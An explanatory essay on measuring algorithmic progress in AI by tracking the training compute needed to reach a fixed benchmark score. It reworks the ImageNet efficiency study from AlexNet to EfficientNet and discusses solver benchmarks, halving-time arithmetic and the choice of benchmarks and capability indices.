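# Measuring the compute needed to reach a fixed benchmark score over time

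## What is measured, and why the score is held fixed

Progress in AI algorithms can be measured by picking a score on a standard test and tracking how much computation developers need to train a model that reaches it. If the computation falls while the score stays fixed, the methods have improved. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, applied this to image recognition. They found that by 2019 researchers could match the accuracy of AlexNet, the 2012 network that set off the present wave of interest in neural networks, with 44 times less computation. Since 2024 several groups have done something similar for language models, and their estimates range from about 3 times less computation a year to about 60 times less, so the details of the procedure matter a good deal.

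### What training costs

A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic that turns an input, such as an image or a stretch of text, into an output, such as a label or a guess at the next word. The arithmetic uses adjustable numbers called parameters. A network like AlexNet has millions of them, and a large language model has billions. Training sets these parameters. A program runs a batch of examples through the network, computes how far the outputs are from the right answers, adjusts each parameter slightly to reduce that error, and repeats the process with the next batch. An epoch is one complete pass through the training examples. Image networks are usually trained for many epochs; Hernandez and Brown trained theirs for 90.

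All of this comes down to additions and multiplications, and each one counts as a floating-point operation, or FLOP. (FLOPS, with a capital S, usually means operations per second, which is the speed of a chip. FLOP here is an amount.) Training compute is the number of FLOP that a training run uses. For an image network it is a simple product:

training compute = FLOP per image × images per epoch × epochs

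Language models train on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) approximates the training compute of these models as 6 × parameters × training tokens. A model with one billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens would take about 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) puts AlexNet, which trained on 1.28 million images, at about 4.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. Such counts normally leave out the trial runs before the final training run, a limitation that OpenAI listed in its summary of the 2020 study.

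Compute is measured in FLOP rather than dollars mainly to keep hardware out of the measurement. Hernandez and Brown give the example of DAWNBench, a competition in cheap and fast training. Entrants cut the cost of reaching 92.9% accuracy on ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark, from $2,323 to $12.60, a factor of 184. The FLOP needed to reach the same accuracy had fallen by a factor of only about 10. Better chips, lower cloud prices and fuller use of each chip also reduce the dollar figure, but they are not improvements in the algorithm.

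### Why a rising score is hard to read

A developer can raise a benchmark score by running the same method with a bigger network and more data, or by finding a better method. The record scores look the same either way. Developers did both at once. Hernandez and Brown cite a 300,000-fold increase in the compute used for the largest training runs between 2012 and 2018.

Researchers can try to divide gains in benchmark scores between compute and algorithms, but the estimates are imprecise. Ho and colleagues attribute 60–95% of the improvement in language models to more compute and the rest to better algorithms. The split also depends on which models are compared. On ImageNet, Erdil and Besiroglu credit algorithms with 65% of the improvement from AlexNet to ResNet50, but only 41% of the improvement from AlexNet to BiT-L, a later and much larger network.

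Gains in score are also hard to compare. Hernandez and Brown point out that going from 94.99% to 99.99% accuracy is far more impressive than going from 89% to 94%. Both are gains of five points, but the first cuts the number of errors about 500-fold and the second doesn't even halve it. So point gains can't meaningfully be added up over the years or compared across benchmarks.

On a graph with training compute along the bottom and the score up the side, each set of methods gives a rising curve, because more compute gives a higher score. Better methods give a new curve, up and to the left of the old one. There is a graph like this in an explainer from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI.

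There are two ways to measure the gap between the curves. One is to measure it vertically, by keeping compute the same and seeing how much the score rises. Erdil and Besiroglu recount such a test, in which Andrej Karpathy took a digit-recognition network from 1989, updated its training methods without extra compute or data, and cut its error rate by more than half. In a newer example from Epoch AI, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b does much better than GPT-3 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, with the same training compute. These comparisons are clean, but they measure the gap in points of accuracy, which have all the problems just described.

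The other way is to compare horizontally, holding the score fixed and measuring how many times less compute the new methods need to reach it. Extra compute can't explain the improvement, because compute is the quantity measured. The result is a ratio, so on any benchmark, a method that reaches the same score with half the compute is twice as efficient. OpenAI compares this to adjusting dollars for inflation, because a given amount of compute achieved more in 2019 than in 2012.

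The separation isn't perfect. If a developer cleans up the training text and then needs half as many tokens, the drop in compute counts as algorithmic progress, although the algorithm is the same. Ho and colleagues concede that their method cannot separate better data from better use of data, and Epoch AI prefers the term "software progress" for this reason. The horizontal gap between the two curves can also be wider at some scores than at others.

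### A definition

Write C(s, t) for the fixed-score compute: the least training compute with which any model published by date t has reached the score s. In symbols,

C(s, t) = min { c(m) : m published by date t, score(m) ≥ s }

where c(m) is the training compute of model m. If the records of the run show when m first reached s, c(m) should stop there, at the crossing point, and leave out the rest of the run.

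A made-up example shows how this behaves. Four models come out in successive years, and the target score is 70.

| Model | Published | Training compute | Score | C(70, t) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 2020 | 100 | 70 | 100 |
| X | 2021 | 400 | 80 | 100 |
| Y | 2022 | 20 | 72 | 20 |
| Z | 2023 | 50 | 74 | 20 |

Model W sets the starting value of C(70, t), the least compute any model has used to reach a score of 70 by time t. Model X has the highest score so far, but C(70, t) stays the same because X doesn't use less compute than W. Model Y is a record-setting model, meaning that it reaches 70 with less compute than every earlier model, so C(70, t) falls. Model Z scores higher than Y but uses more compute, so C(70, t) stays the same.

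Fixed-score compute can therefore only stay flat or drop as time passes, and it drops in steps. It can only stay flat or rise as the target gets harder, since any model that scores 80 has also passed 70. It is undefined until a model reaches the target, so C(80, t) does not exist until X appears in 2021. Fixed-score compute is also an upper limit on the compute needed to reach the target. If a laboratory keeps a recipe that uses less compute private, or if nobody trains a low-compute model to an old standard, C(s, t) stays the same even if methods have improved.

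### Total gain, yearly factor, halving time

Papers report the decline in at least three forms, and it is easy to compare the wrong ones.

Suppose C(s, t) falls over T years from one value to a lower one. The total gain G is the first divided by the second. If the decline is steady, compute shrinks by the same factor f every year, so f multiplied by itself T times gives G, and

f = G^(1/T)

The halving time h, in months, is the time in which the accumulated factor reaches 2. That means f^(h/12) = 2, and taking logarithms gives

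h = 12 × ln 2 / ln f

or, going the other way, f = 2^(12/h).

A 44-fold gain over seven years equals a gain of about 1.7 times a year (44^(1/7)), or a halving time of 15.4 months. Hernandez and Brown give 16 months, which Erdil and Besiroglu convert to efficiency growth of 68% a year, since 2^(12/16) is 1.68. These figures all describe roughly the same rate, which is much slower than "3 times a year", or growth of 200% a year.

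The faster rates in the table below come from language models. The rate of 3× per year is from Ho and colleagues. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's analysis of models from 2023 to 2025, gives a range of 16× to 60× per year.

| Times less compute each year | Halving time | Total gain after two years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 | 15.4 months | 2.9 times |
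| 3 | 7.6 months | 9 times |
| 16 | 3.0 months | 256 times |
| 60 | 2.0 months | 3,600 times |

After two years, a halving time of two months gives a reduction in compute 16 times as large as a halving time of three months. Rounding can cause similar errors. Ho and colleagues' central estimate is a halving time of 8.4 months, or a 2.7-fold reduction each year, which later writers round to 3. Over nine years, the 8.4-month halving time compounds to a reduction of about 7,400-fold, while the rounded rate gives about 19,700-fold.

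The formulas also assume a steady decline and give a yearly rate for any two models, even ones released a month apart, so a rate is of little use without its time span.

### The precedent: optimisation software

Comparing methods by the computation they need to reach the same result is older than machine learning. Computer scientists compare sorting algorithms by the number of operations they need to sort the same list. For a list of n items, quicksort needs on the order of n log n operations, and many simpler methods need on the order of n². For a million items, that is roughly 20 million operations against a trillion. Both methods produce the same sorted list, so they can be compared by operation count alone. Neural networks, by contrast, give approximate answers, and nobody can derive in advance how many training steps a network will need for a given accuracy, as Erdil and Besiroglu note.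 Researchers therefore have to choose a target score and measure the compute used to reach it in real training runs.

Mixed-integer programming means finding the best plan under a set of linear constraints when some of the quantities must be whole numbers. *A Brief History of Linear and Mixed-Integer Programming Computation* (Bixby, 2012) mentions early users who chose which coal mines to close and which ships to deploy. Businesses buy programs called solvers to do this. In late 2007 Robert Bixby took twelve released versions of one solver, CPLEX, recompiled them for a bank of identical machines, and ran each on the same 1,892 real-world problems, with a limit of 30,000 seconds per problem. The hardware and the required answer stayed the same, and only the code changed. He measured the speed-up from each version to the next and multiplied these together, which gave a total factor of over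 29,000. The first version of another solver, Gurobi, roughly matched the last of those CPLEX versions in public tests, and later Gurobi releases added a further factor of 16.2.

Hernandez and Brown converted this into a doubling of speed every 13 months for 21 years. That matches the combined speedup of about 470,000 (29,000 × 16.2), which is nearly 19 doublings in 252 months. They estimate that hardware improved about 1,500-fold over the same period. They also warn that Bixby had an incentive to show large gains, because he was the chief executive of Gurobi, which made one of the solvers he measured.

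His incentives worry me less than the multiplication does, or would, if there were no second measurement to set beside it.

Koch, Berthold and colleagues (2022), in *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020*, cite a study by Andrea Lodi that compared the first and last of those CPLEX versions directly on 1,734 problems and found a speed-up of 67.9 times. By the formula above, speed doubled about every 32 months, compared with every 13 months by Bixby's chain of comparisons.

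The likely cause is the problems that the old version could not finish. CPLEX 1.2 solved only 15% of Lodi's test problems within 30,000 seconds. If the average counts each failure as 30,000 seconds, when the true time might have been a year, the direct comparison overstates the old version's speed. Bixby's step-by-step comparison suffers less from this because neighbouring versions fail on similar problems. But each step uses a different set of problems, so the product of the steps may not equal the speed-up on any one set. In their own test, Koch and colleagues measured a speed-up of about 50 times from 2001 to 2020, excluding 149 problems that no old solver could solve within 24 hours. They remark that an analyst can reach any speed-up by adding more such problems and allowing more time.

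Hernandez and Brown avoid the time limit by starting their measurements only once some model has reached the target score. As a result, they measure catch-up progress, the fall in compute needed to match an existing result, and miss whatever first made that result possible.

### The steps of a measurement

For neural networks, the work goes in this order:

1. Choose a benchmark and a target score. Early models must have reached the target, and the test must have stayed comparable over the years.
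2. Reconstruct the training compute of each model. Most papers don't report it, so the analyst works it out from the architecture, the size of the dataset and the number of epochs.
3. Find the crossing point. A model that finishes far above the target passed it earlier in the run, and charging it for the whole run makes it look too expensive.
4. Decide how to treat compute that went into other models, such as a larger "teacher" whose outputs the new model trained on, or an earlier training run on outside data.
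5. Decide how to treat the search before the final run: the failed attempts, and the trials of different hyperparameters, which are settings such as the size of each training step.
6. Keep only the record-setting models, plot the logarithm of their compute against their publication dates, and fit a straight line. Its slope gives the halving time. There are often only a handful of records, so a single model can shift the slope a long way.

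## The ImageNet study, from AlexNet to EfficientNet

Hernandez and Brown carried out nearly all of these steps on one benchmark and published enough detail for a reader to redo most of the arithmetic.

### The target and the recipe

ImageNet is a collection of labelled photographs. In the standard test, a network sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. Top-5 accuracy is the share of photographs for which the right category is among the network's five best guesses. Top-1 accuracy counts only the best guess, so it is lower for the same network.

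Hernandez and Brown set the target at 79.1% top-5 accuracy, below the 83.0% reported in the original AlexNet paper. The lower figure comes from an AlexNet that they trained themselves and tested on a single central crop of each photograph, a method that not all of the original papers used. Using their own AlexNet as the baseline meant that every network they trained was evaluated the same way.

They then collected other architectures. A network's architecture is how many layers it has, what each layer computes and how the layers connect. Most of the code came from the example models in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, and the rest from other public re-implementations. Hernandez and Brown trained fifteen of the sixteen architectures in the comparison, and EfficientNet's creators supplied the figures for the other one.

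The fifteen networks trained in almost the same way, for 90 epochs in batches of 256 images, with the same momentum (how strongly past adjustments carry over into new ones) and weight decay (how strongly training pulls the parameters towards zero). The main difference was the learning rate, which sets how far each adjustment moves the parameters. It started at 0.01 for GoogLeNet and VGG, which are older designs, and at 0.1 for the later ones. A check on one network, ResNet-18, compared three starting rates and three amounts of total reduction in the rate, and PyTorch's suggested settings did best.

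They did little other tuning, so the differences between networks depend less on how much effort went into each one, but some networks did worse than they could have. Their MobileNet v2 finished at 68.5% top-1 accuracy, against 72.0% in the original paper, and their ShuffleNet v1 finished at 64.6%, against 67.6%. Better-tuned versions might have reached the target sooner.

The study calculated each network's training compute by multiplying the number of epochs it needed to match AlexNet's accuracy by the FLOP per image and by the 1.28 million images in an epoch.

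### The record-setting models

Five networks set records after AlexNet. The table combines the paper's figures with dates from OpenAI's *Algorithmic Efficiency SOTA Submissions* (2020), a public list of the records. A gigaFLOP is 10⁹ operations and a petaFLOP is 10¹⁵.

| Model | Date | Epochs to target | GigaFLOP per image | Total petaFLOP | Gain from fewer epochs | Gain from cheaper epochs | Total gain |
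|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | June 2012 | 90 | 0.77 | 266.1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GoogLeNet | Sept 2014 | 8 | 2.00 | 61.4 | 11 | 0.38 | 4.3 |
| MobileNet v1 | April 2017 | 11 | 0.57 | 24.0 | 8.2 | 1.35 | 11 |
| ShuffleNet v1 | July 2017 | 24 | 0.14 | 12.9 | 3.8 | 5.5 | 21 |
| ShuffleNet v2 | June 2018 | 20 | 0.14 | 10.8 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 25 |
| EfficientNet-b0 | May 2019 | 4 | 0.39 | 6.0 | 22 | 2.0 | 44 |

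The two partial gains multiply to give the total, apart from rounding. GoogLeNet's 0.38 means that each of its epochs took about 2.6 times as much compute as one of AlexNet's, but it needed 8 epochs instead of 90. The ShuffleNets, which were designed for mobile phones, got their gains mostly by using little compute per image. EfficientNet-b0 uses nearly three times as much compute per image as ShuffleNet v2 but needs a fifth of the epochs.

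Some of the best-known networks are among the ten that set no record. ResNet-50 is far more accurate than AlexNet at the end of training, but it took 119 petaFLOP to reach the target of AlexNet's accuracy, almost twice as much as the older GoogLeNet. VGG-11 and Wide ResNet-50 took 368 and 308 petaFLOP, more than AlexNet itself, even though VGG-11 finished with a higher accuracy than AlexNet, at 86.8%.

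The records also came at uneven intervals. No model beat GoogLeNet for 31 months, and then three new records were set in under 15 months. The 16-month halving time is an average over seven years, with only six points on the record line. Over the same period, Moore's law at its original rate of doubling every two years would have made a given computation 11 times cheaper.

### Recomputing two rows

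The paper's appendix lists the totals under the heading "teraflop/s-days". One teraflop/s-day is a trillion operations a second for a day, or 8.64 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. In that unit, AlexNet's total of 266.1 would be 2.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, nearly 50 times the 4.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP that Erdil and Besiroglu use for the same network.

The formula printed with the figures gives a different answer again. For AlexNet it comes to 90 × 0.77 × 1.28 = 88.7 petaFLOP, exactly a third of 266.1. So the totals seem to be in petaFLOP, with an extra factor of 3:

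AlexNet: 3 × 90 × 0.77 × 1.28 = 266.1 petaFLOP

EfficientNet-b0: 3 × 4 × 0.39 × 1.28 = 6.0 petaFLOP

The 3 is probably there because training includes both a forward pass, which runs each image through the network, and a backward pass, which works out how to change each parameter and takes about twice as much compute. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, an earlier analysis of training compute, multiplies by 3 for this reason. The units are clear from the public list of records, which gives 3.1 teraflop/s-days for AlexNet and 0.069 for EfficientNet-b0. These match 266.1 and 6.0 petaFLOP, at 86.4 petaFLOP per teraflop/s-day.

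Some other totals are still about twice as large as these because they count operations differently. Neural networks mostly multiply two numbers and add the result to a running sum. OpenAI counted that pair as two operations in the earlier analysis and arrived at about 470 petaFLOP for AlexNet, while the 266.1 figure comes from counting it as one. Likewise, *Compute and Energy Consumption Trends in Deep Learning Inference* (2021) puts AlexNet at 1.42 gigaFLOP per image, nearly twice 0.77.

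The factor of 3 and the convention for multiply-adds don't change the 44-fold gain, because both cancel in the ratio 266.1 / 6.0. They do matter to anyone who copies the 266.1 figure into a dataset of training runs from other papers.

### The learning-rate schedule

A learning-rate schedule sets the learning rate for each epoch. A high rate early on lets a network learn quickly, but it also makes the network overshoot, so accuracy stalls until the rate falls. A common schedule kept the rate constant for 30 epochs and then cut it tenfold, and accuracy jumped soon after the cut.

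In Hernandez and Brown's first runs, the jump in accuracy after a cut in the learning rate pushed many networks past 79.1% at exactly epoch 31, whatever their architecture, so the epoch count mostly reflected when the schedule cut the rate. They therefore lowered the rate gradually instead of in steps for every network except AlexNet. The final accuracies hardly changed, but the networks reached the target much earlier, and the measured efficiency often rose by a factor of 2 to 4.

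With the smooth schedule, ResNet-50 reaches the target after 8 epochs. If it had done so only at epoch 31, training would have taken 3 × 31 × 3.86 × 1.28 = 460 petaFLOP, and ResNet-50 would have appeared to need much more compute than AlexNet instead of half as much.

A factor of 2 to 4 from a single setting is large in a study that found a factor of 44 over seven years. At one halving every 16 months, it equals 16 to 32 months of progress. The developers of these networks had little reason to adjust that setting, because they cared about accuracy at the end of training, which the smooth schedule barely affects.

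The change also makes the gain harder to date. The study counts GoogLeNet's gain as progress made by 2014, but the gain may depend in part on a schedule that Hernandez and Brown chose years later. A researcher who trained GoogLeNet by the usual recipe in 2014 might not have seen a 4.3-fold reduction in compute.

### AlexNet's slow finish

The study sets the target at AlexNet's final accuracy, so it counts all 90 epochs of AlexNet's training. Later networks finish above the target, so the study counts only the epochs they need to reach it.

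Counting all 90 epochs of AlexNet's training puts it at a disadvantage, because the last epochs added very little accuracy. AlexNet reached 78.8% by epoch 62, just after the second of its learning-rate cuts, which came every 30 epochs. The other 28 epochs added 0.3 points. If the original run had stopped at epoch 62, the measured efficiency gain would have been about 30-fold (44 × 62/90) instead of 44-fold, and the halving time from AlexNet to EfficientNet would have been about 17 months instead of 15.4. Hernandez and Brown report the 30-fold figure in a footnote and say that any fix they know of would make the measurement much harder to explain.

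SqueezeNet was designed to match AlexNet with few parameters, and it uses less than half as much compute per image. But its final accuracy of 80.6% is also barely above the 79.1% target, so it needs 53 epochs to reach that target. A network that will end at 90% passes 79.1% early, while its accuracy is still climbing steeply. Later networks therefore need fewer epochs partly because their final accuracy is higher.

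Other biases understate the gain. AlexNet's developers tuned it for the accuracy it reached, while the developers of later networks tuned them for much higher accuracies, not for reaching AlexNet's accuracy quickly. The AlexNet that Hernandez and Brown trained also started from better initial parameter values than the original, which may have reduced the compute the baseline needed. They think the 44-fold figure is more likely too low than too high. They may be right, but the only bias they quantify is the 62-epoch effect, which lowers the gain.

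The last record also needs some caution, because EfficientNet-b0 used a different training recipe from the other fifteen networks. EfficientNet normally starts with five warm-up epochs, during which the learning rate climbs from a low value to its full size. For this comparison, one of its creators trained it with a single warm-up epoch, and it reached AlexNet's level after 4 epochs. If the usual warm-up had delayed this by the full four extra epochs, EfficientNet-b0 would have needed 8 epochs and 12.0 petaFLOP, more than ShuffleNet v2, and the gain over seven years would have stayed at 25 times instead of rising to 44. The real delay would probably have been shorter, since a network learns something during warm-up.

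### A second target

The rate may depend on the target, and 79.1% was an easy one by the standards of 2019. Hernandez and Brown therefore made a quick check at 92.9% top-5 accuracy, the level of ResNet-50. EfficientNet-b1, a slightly larger relative of b0, reached it after 71 epochs. They estimated that the compute needed had fallen by a factor of 10, halving every 17 months, close to the 16 months at AlexNet's level. Their comparisons over shorter periods in translation, Go and the video game Dota 2 gave faster rates.

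The published figures for this check are inconsistent, though. They list a 10-fold gain over four years, which is a halving time of 14.4 months. The public list of records shows 17 teraflop/s-days for ResNet-50 and 0.75 for EfficientNet-b1, a ratio of 23, but gives the gain as 10.

The formula above gives a smaller gain. If ResNet-50 needed all 90 epochs, it used 3 × 90 × 3.86 × 1.28 = 1,334 petaFLOP. EfficientNet-b1 does about 0.70 gigaFLOP per image, counting each multiply-add once, so it used 3 × 71 × 0.70 × 1.28 = 191 petaFLOP. That is a 7-fold gain in four years, or a halving time of 17 months. So the 17-month figure may be right and the factor of 10 too high. The 0.75 in the public list is close to what the formula gives without the factor of 3.

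The halving time at the harder target is between 14 and 17 months, whether the gain is 7 or 10. This is somewhat reassuring, although both checks use the same benchmark and end with an EfficientNet.

The cost of running a finished network fell at a similar pace. A ShuffleNet matched AlexNet with 18 times fewer operations per image after five years, and EfficientNet-b0 matched ResNet-50 with 10 times fewer after three and a half, which Hernandez and Brown convert to halving times of 15 and 13 months. The same progress also appears as higher accuracy at a fixed cost. AlexNet and EfficientNet-b1 do almost the same number of operations per image, and their top-1 accuracies are 56.5% and 79.1%. (That 79.1% has nothing to do with the top-5 target; the match is a coincidence.)

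### Why training got cheaper

Hernandez and Brown attribute the fall in compute to sparsity, batch normalisation, residual connections, better scaling and architecture search. They measured the effect of removing individual improvements only in a few small tests, so they rely partly on what each network's designers said about it. They add that designers have an incentive to stress what is new.

Sparsity means leaving out many possible connections between one layer and the next. GoogLeNet's designers gave it as their main inspiration, and ShuffleNet replaced one of the most compute-intensive dense operations with a sparser version. Batch normalisation keeps training stable by rescaling the values inside a network using the statistics of each batch. Its inventors reported matching the accuracy of Inception, the design family that includes GoogLeNet, with 14 times fewer operations. When Hernandez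 and Brown tried to train a ShuffleNet without batch normalisation, the network did not learn at all. ShuffleNet and EfficientNet both use residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output so that information can skip over layers.

Hernandez and Brown roughly divide ShuffleNet v2's 25-fold gain among its sources. If sparsity accounts for the 4.3-fold gain that GoogLeNet achieved, 25 / 4.3 leaves a 5.8-fold gain for batch normalisation and residual connections together. But the figure for batch normalisation alone is 14-fold, and 4.3 × 14 is 60, more than the entire gain from AlexNet to EfficientNet. Hernandez and Brown acknowledge that the separate gains don't multiply in any simple way.

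Scaling means choosing the right size of network for the target. ResNet-50 is larger than it needs to be to reach the 79.1% target. A shallower, narrower version trained on smaller images reached it with 2.1 times less compute. That would cut the total from 119 to about 56 petaFLOP, below GoogLeNet's 61, so a smaller ResNet might have set a record soon after the design appeared in 2015. The list of records therefore depends on which network sizes people published and tested, as well as on when they had the idea.

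EfficientNet came out of an architecture search, in which a program tries many designs and keeps the best. ShuffleNet v2 needed 1.8 times as much compute as EfficientNet to reach the target score. EfficientNet's figure of 6.0 petaFLOP excludes the compute spent on the search.

### A statistical estimate

Erdil and Besiroglu used a different method on ImageNet and found that the compute needed to reach a fixed accuracy halved about every nine months. They fitted an equation to roughly a hundred published models, without training any themselves. The equation predicts a model's top-1 accuracy from its year, training compute and number of training images.

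The equation treats accuracy as the product of two terms, one for compute and one for data, each between 0 and 1. The compute term rises with a quantity C:

C = a + b × (year − 2012) + c × ln(compute)

Here b is the gain from one more year of better methods, and c is the gain from each unit of the logarithm of compute. A year is therefore worth as much as multiplying compute by k, where c × ln k = b. Their estimates are b = 0.159 and c = 0.154, so ln k is 1.03 and k is about 2.8. The halving time is

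12 × ln 2 × c / b = 8.1 months

To estimate the uncertainty, they refitted the equation on many resampled versions of the dataset. The average halving time was 8.95 months, with a 95% interval from 3.55 to 25.40 months. The compute needed falls by a factor of about 10 per year at the short end of that interval and 1.4 at the long end.

Hernandez and Brown retrained old and new architectures with nearly the same recipe to reach one fixed, fairly easy accuracy. Erdil and Besiroglu instead compared models' published results across the whole range of accuracies, with each model trained by whatever methods its developers used. They think that an easy target understates progress, and that retraining old networks with current software hides some of the software improvement since those networks came out.

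Neither explanation fully accounts for the gap. Their equation gives a halving time of 7.7 months at 60% top-1 accuracy, near AlexNet's level, so the easy target explains little of the difference between 9 and 16 months. The software they mention, such as faster libraries for graphics chips, mostly speeds up each operation without changing how many there are, so it should have little effect on a FLOP count.

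The choice of models may matter more. Erdil and Besiroglu left out re-implementations and models found by architecture search, which excludes EfficientNet, the end point of the 44-fold gain. They also warn that their dataset is small, that very different parameter values fit it almost equally well, and that they assumed a constant rate of progress because they couldn't tell from the data whether the rate changed. Epoch AI notes in its summary of the work that the 16-month estimate lies within the interval of 4 to 25 months around the nine-month estimate. Both studies found that the compute needed was falling quickly, but the nine-month figure is too uncertain to show that 16 months is wrong.

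### After 2019

Nobody appears to have extended the record series past 2019. When OpenAI announced the study in 2020, it promised to keep tracking the records and invited researchers to submit new ones. The last entry in its public list is EfficientNet, from May 2019, and the last change to the repository dates from June 2020. Hernandez and Brown wrote that gains of only 2 times every five years would be a clear sign of a slowdown, but without newer records the series can't be used to check for one.

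The nearest thing to a continuation is the work of Erdil and Besiroglu. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) describes it as extending the analysis to 2022. Erdil and Besiroglu include later models, but they fit a trend and don't report new records for the least compute needed to reach AlexNet's accuracy.

Other groups continued to hold accuracy fixed but measured time or money instead. Stanford DAWN's page for DAWNBench, its competition in cheap training, lists a March 2020 entry that reached 93.05% on ImageNet for $7.43, down from the earlier record of $12.60. In MLPerf, a contest in training speed, the time to train a ResNet on ImageNet fell from 6.2 minutes in December 2018 to 47 seconds in July 2020, according to *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021), but the entrants used far more hardware. Jordan (2024), in *94% on CIFAR-10 in 3.29 Seconds on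 a Single GPU*, reached his target on one graphics chip, so extra hardware did not contribute to the result. But CIFAR-10 is a different and much easier set of small images, and a time in seconds still depends on the chip and on how fully the software uses it.

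## Choosing a benchmark and a target score

ImageNet suited this kind of measurement unusually well because researchers used it for years, its photographs and labels stayed the same, and AlexNet's accuracy was low enough for many later networks to pass it. Language models have no benchmark quite like that, so analysts either use a test that covers only part of the period or combine many tests into an index.

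### What makes a target usable

The benchmark must have several years of results from models tested in the same way. The target score must be within reach of early models but not near the top of the scale. Training compute must be known for several of the models that reach the target.

Many benchmarks don't last long enough for measuring a trend over time. Hernandez and Brown pointed out that AI systems took 15 years to reach human level on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, seven years on ImageNet, and nine months on GLUE, a set of language tests. Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI* puts the usual life of a benchmark at one to three years, after which the best models all score near the maximum and the benchmark is saturated.

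The trend is hard to see on a benchmark with a short life. With a halving time of 16 months, compute falls by a factor of only 1.5 in nine months. The learning-rate schedule in the ImageNet study changed the results by a factor of 2 to 4, so a similar choice would outweigh nine months of progress.

Errors in the score also turn into errors in compute. Suppose that doubling the training compute adds g points to a model's score. If the reported score is off by d points, the compute needed to reach the target is off by a factor of

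2^(d/g)

If each doubling of compute adds 5 points, a 10-point error in the score changes the compute estimate by a factor of 4, or about 15 months of progress at 3 times a year. Each doubling adds less near the top of the scale, and at 1 point per doubling, a 2-point error has the same effect. For example, AlexNet's last 0.3 points made the difference between a 30-fold and a 44-fold gain.

Errors in a benchmark can also lower the highest score a good model can get. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* reports that the first version of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, had an error rate of 43% in the three easier tiers and 40% in the hardest. So a target of 80% on that version would have made little sense.

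Random guessing scores about 25% on a test with four options per question, so a target of 30% barely separates a trained model from guessing. If only the newest model reaches the target, there is one record, which isn't enough to measure how the required compute changes over time.

Missing data can also distort the trend. In the discussion of Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Epoch staff note that they have much less compute data for closed models and that they test frontier models first, so their coverage of smaller models is patchier. But smaller models are the most likely to set records for low compute. Leaving out an early low-compute model makes the series start too high and the decline look too steep, while leaving out a late one makes the decline look too slow.

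### One benchmark, several ways to run it

Different test methods explain part of the gap between the original AlexNet's 83.0% and the 79.1% that Hernandez and Brown measured. AlexNet's creators ran ten versions of each photograph through the network (four corners, the centre, and mirror images of all five) and averaged its predictions. Without the averaging they got 81.7%. The remaining 2.6 points presumably come from differences in training.

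If Hernandez and Brown had kept 83.0% as the target and still tested the later networks on a single crop, those networks would have had to train for longer, and SqueezeNet, which finished at 80.6%, would never have reached the target. AlexNet's compute would have stayed the same, so the measured gain would have been less than 44-fold.

For language models, the oldest common measure is perplexity, the exponential of a model's average loss per token. A lower perplexity means the model predicts text better. But the average depends on how the developer splits the text into tokens. Two models with the same total loss of 4,600 on a 1,000-word passage predict it equally well. If the first model reads whole words, its average loss is 4.6 and its perplexity is 99. If the second splits the passage into 1,300 tokens, its average loss is 3.54 and its perplexity is 34. An analyst can fix this by dividing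 both totals by the number of words.

Context length is harder to correct for afterwards. A model usually predicts the next word better from the previous 1,000 words than from only the previous 100, so two papers can report different perplexities for the same trained model.

Evaluations on question-answering benchmarks differ in their prompts, tools and grading. Anthropic claimed 65% for its model Claude 3.5 Sonnet on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Epoch AI got 55% in its own runs and attributes the gap to evaluation settings. At 5 points per doubling of compute, this 10-point gap corresponds to a factor of 4 in compute, as in the example above.

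Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, has loosened the limits in some of its tests. One test, in which models work by typing commands into a computer, allowed 100 steps and a million input tokens per attempt, but its replacement had a higher step limit and no token limit. On a scientific programming test, the company raised the time allowed for a program to run from 60 to 300 seconds because the grader was failing correct programs for being slow. These changes are sensible, but if an analyst compares scores from before and after them, some of the apparent progress comes from the looser limits.

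### Capability indices

A capability index combines many benchmarks into one score per model, so it can outlast any single benchmark. The two indices analysts use most for this purpose work quite differently.

The Epoch Capabilities Index borrows its method from educational testing, where students who sat different exams still need comparable marks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the model behind it:

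score(m, b) = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

C_m is the capability of model m, D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, and α_b is the benchmark's slope, which determines how quickly scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives an example with two benchmarks of the same difficulty, 145.4. ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, has a slope of 0.21, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, has a slope of 0.08. For a model with a capability of 150, the formula gives

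ARC-AGI: σ(0.21 × 4.6) = 72%

WeirdML: σ(0.08 × 4.6) = 59%

Scores of 72% on one test and 59% on the other correspond to the same capability, so an analyst can compare two models that never took the same test. The slope also affects how much an error in the score matters. Around the middle of the scale, a 5-point error shifts the capability estimate by about 1 index point on ARC-AGI and 2.5 on WeirdML. But WeirdML covers a wider range of capability, with about 35 index points between scores of 20% and 80%, compared with about 13 on ARC-AGI.

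Ho, Denain and colleagues fitted all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, using 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. This is about a fifth of the 6,802 scores that testing every model on every benchmark would have given, so the fit depends on models tested on several of the same benchmarks. The fit uses neither release dates nor training compute. If compute went into the index, measuring the compute needed to reach a fixed index score would be circular.

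The index's scale is arbitrary, and Epoch AI sets it by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5. By June 2026 the index covered 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. A model now needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% to be included.

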